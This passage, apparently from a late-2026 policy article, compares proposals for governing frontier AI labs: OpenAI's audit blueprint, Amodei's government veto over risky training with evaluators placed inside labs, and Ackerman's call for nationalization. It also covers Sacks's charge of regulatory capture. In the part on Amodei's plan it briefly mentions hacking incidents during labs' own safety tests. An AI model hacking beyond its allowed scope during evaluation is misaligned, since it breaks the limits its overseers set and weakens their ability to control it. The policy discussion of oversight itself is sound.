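The blueprint provides for much more outside scrutiny than the government's unpublished framework does. Labs could share models with independent researchers before or during CAISI's review. An independent auditor would check each large developer every year. Assessors certified by CAISI would also periodically examine each large developer's security, internal use of powerful models and progress toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. The law would protect whistleblowers. Labs would have to guard unreleased weights against hackers and disloyal staff, though the blueprint does not specify how strong the protection must be.

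OpenAI also writes that no single company should decide the pace of AI development. Its plan would give elected officials far better information about that pace, but they would need another law to slow a lab down.

### Amodei's plan: a government veto over training

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to give the government the power to block risky training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he also proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the labs. A lab would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. He opposes a general pause.

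An evaluator inside a lab could notice a problem months before a test timed to a model's release would find it, perhaps early enough to prevent accidents like the hacking incidents during the labs' own safety tests. But evaluators would be new targets for foreign spies, so they would need vetting and limits on their access to the weights. They might also become reluctant to criticize the engineers if they worked beside the same ones for years.

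Anthropic has also been promoting a draft bill that would let regulators block a model's release if it could do enough harm. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, gives the thresholds as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage, and presents them as permission to hurt up to 50 people. That is unfair, because a threshold for blocking a release does not make smaller harms legal. But it's reasonable to ask why a company should help set the thresholds.

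### Security as a public responsibility

In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Just Security, November 30, 2026), Feldman, Xiao and Dagher argue that Washington must treat lab security as a national security responsibility instead of a private business decision. Both hawks and safety advocates could agree with that.

The principle does not settle the larger argument, because a government can take responsibility for security without deciding which models are too dangerous. Making the president responsible would allow faster action than waiting for Congress. It would also give the sitting president more influence over the labs and make the arrangement easier for a later president to drop.

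### Nationalization argued from the left

Spencer Ackerman, a journalist critical of the American security state, wants the government to take the companies without compensating their owners. He argues that a few billionaires control a weapon of mass destruction and that the public must assert its sovereignty over them. After readers mistook his first column for a call to bail out the industry, he wrote that he had not known how much France paid when it nationalized companies in the 1980s, and that he wanted nothing similar.

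Ackerman bases part of his case on safety researchers, citing Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and Jacob Coxon, who left the company because he thought the labs were gambling with people's lives. Ackerman writes that people outside the labs cannot tell whether such warnings are sincere or meant to impress investors, but he thinks the labs' owners should not stay in charge in either case.

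Ackerman suggests using the Defense Production Act, but that would be difficult. Hegseth had threatened to use the act just to change Anthropic's terms of service, and even that was legally doubtful. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress, and the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. Ackerman's plan would probably require a new law and a great deal of money.

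He objects to the AI industry embedding itself in the security state, but his plan could also hand the models to that same state if they were seized under a defense law. The people in charge could include Hegseth and Michael, who had tried to remove Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, who also favor public ownership in some circumstances, would require the resulting agencies to be open and answerable to Congress. Without such rules, nationalization would change who owns the weights but give the public no more say over them.

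### Weights, evidence and the power to stop

| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who sees the evidence | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal practice in late 2026 | The labs | The labs, the NSA and other officials, mostly in secret | The labs, and officials through requests or export controls |
| OpenAI's blueprint | The labs, with legal security duties | CAISI, auditors and certified assessors, with findings published | The developer |
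| Amodei's plan | The labs | Outside testers and evaluators inside the labs | The government, by blocking risky training |
| Ackerman's nationalization | The government | Whoever the government lets in | The government |

The cryptography episode is useful for comparing them. Suppose a lab discovers during testing that an unreleased model can weaken the encryption banks use.

Under OpenAI's blueprint, the lab might not have to tell anyone immediately. The lab's duty to report incidents covers deployed models, and CAISI's mandatory test comes before public release. An assessor might learn of the discovery at the next periodic review. Under Amodei's plan, an evaluator already on site could see it immediately, and officials could stop the lab from training a stronger version.

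If the government owned the lab, it would also own the discovery, which would remove the main legal obstacle to classifying it. Officials could warn the public, as they did in December, or they could keep the weakness secret so that the NSA could read foreign messages. If they kept it secret, the lab's staff could go to prison for revealing it. In the real case, two private companies were able to publish their own statement when rumors spread. The statement was far from full disclosure, but it gave the public a second account to compare with the government's.

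### Sacks's objections

David Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to the Axios article *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The phrase describes companies shaping the rules for their own industry, often to keep out competitors.

His charge has some merit, because risk assessments, outside tests and resident evaluators cost a small company proportionally more than a large one, and Anthropic would be helping to write rules that it could easily afford to follow. A law could reduce this problem by applying only to developers that train the most capable models, as OpenAI proposes for CAISI's tests.

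Other parts of the plan support the charge less. The waiting period would mostly hold back the leading labs, including Anthropic, and help those behind them catch up. A China hawk could make the stronger objection that some of the labs catching up would be Chinese.

Secret rules can also protect large companies, as critics of the administration's unpublished review framework had argued. Someone worried about regulatory capture has good reason to want that framework published. Sacks can argue for publishing it as a member of the force that must recommend what role the government should play.

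### Hawks and safety advocates on both sides

By the end of 2026, a person's fear of China or of losing control of AI no longer predicted whether they wanted the state in charge.

Among those worried about China, the congressional U.S.-China commission wants a national AGI program, and Senator Josh Hawley wants mandatory testing. Feith and Mahmood want better security at private labs but don't propose that the government run them. Sacks is the strongest defender of the companies' freedom to release their models.

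Safety advocates are just as divided. Aschenbrenner wants a government project, while Davidson and Hadshar lean against merging the labs. Amodei would leave the labs in private hands but let officials block their training. Barnett and Scher want governments to halt frontier development worldwide, yet oppose an American national project.

On the left, Ackerman wants confiscation. Conner, at the liberal Center for American Progress, would give the president temporary power to restrict models, subject to review by the courts and Congress. Hawley's partner on his bill, Richard Blumenthal, is a Democrat, and the letter on Budd's website defends open research from the Republican side.

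Much of this disagreement is about whom people trust. Ackerman and Aschenbrenner have very different politics, but both consider AI a weapon too dangerous to leave with chief executives. Sacks and Davidson also disagree about a great deal, but both worry that new controls could entrench a few powerful people. Sacks has the heads of the largest labs in mind, while Davidson thinks it could equally be the president and his officials.

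Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had backed Amodei's call in September for slower development, but in December OpenAI and Anthropic argued publicly against slowing research in cryptography. Commercial interest may partly explain this difference, because a law that binds every lab burdens each of them less than a private request to one or two. There is also a principled reason to prefer a law, since a company can challenge a published rule in court and outsiders can see whether officials apply it fairly. The public knows of the NSA's reported request only because somebody talked to a newspaper.
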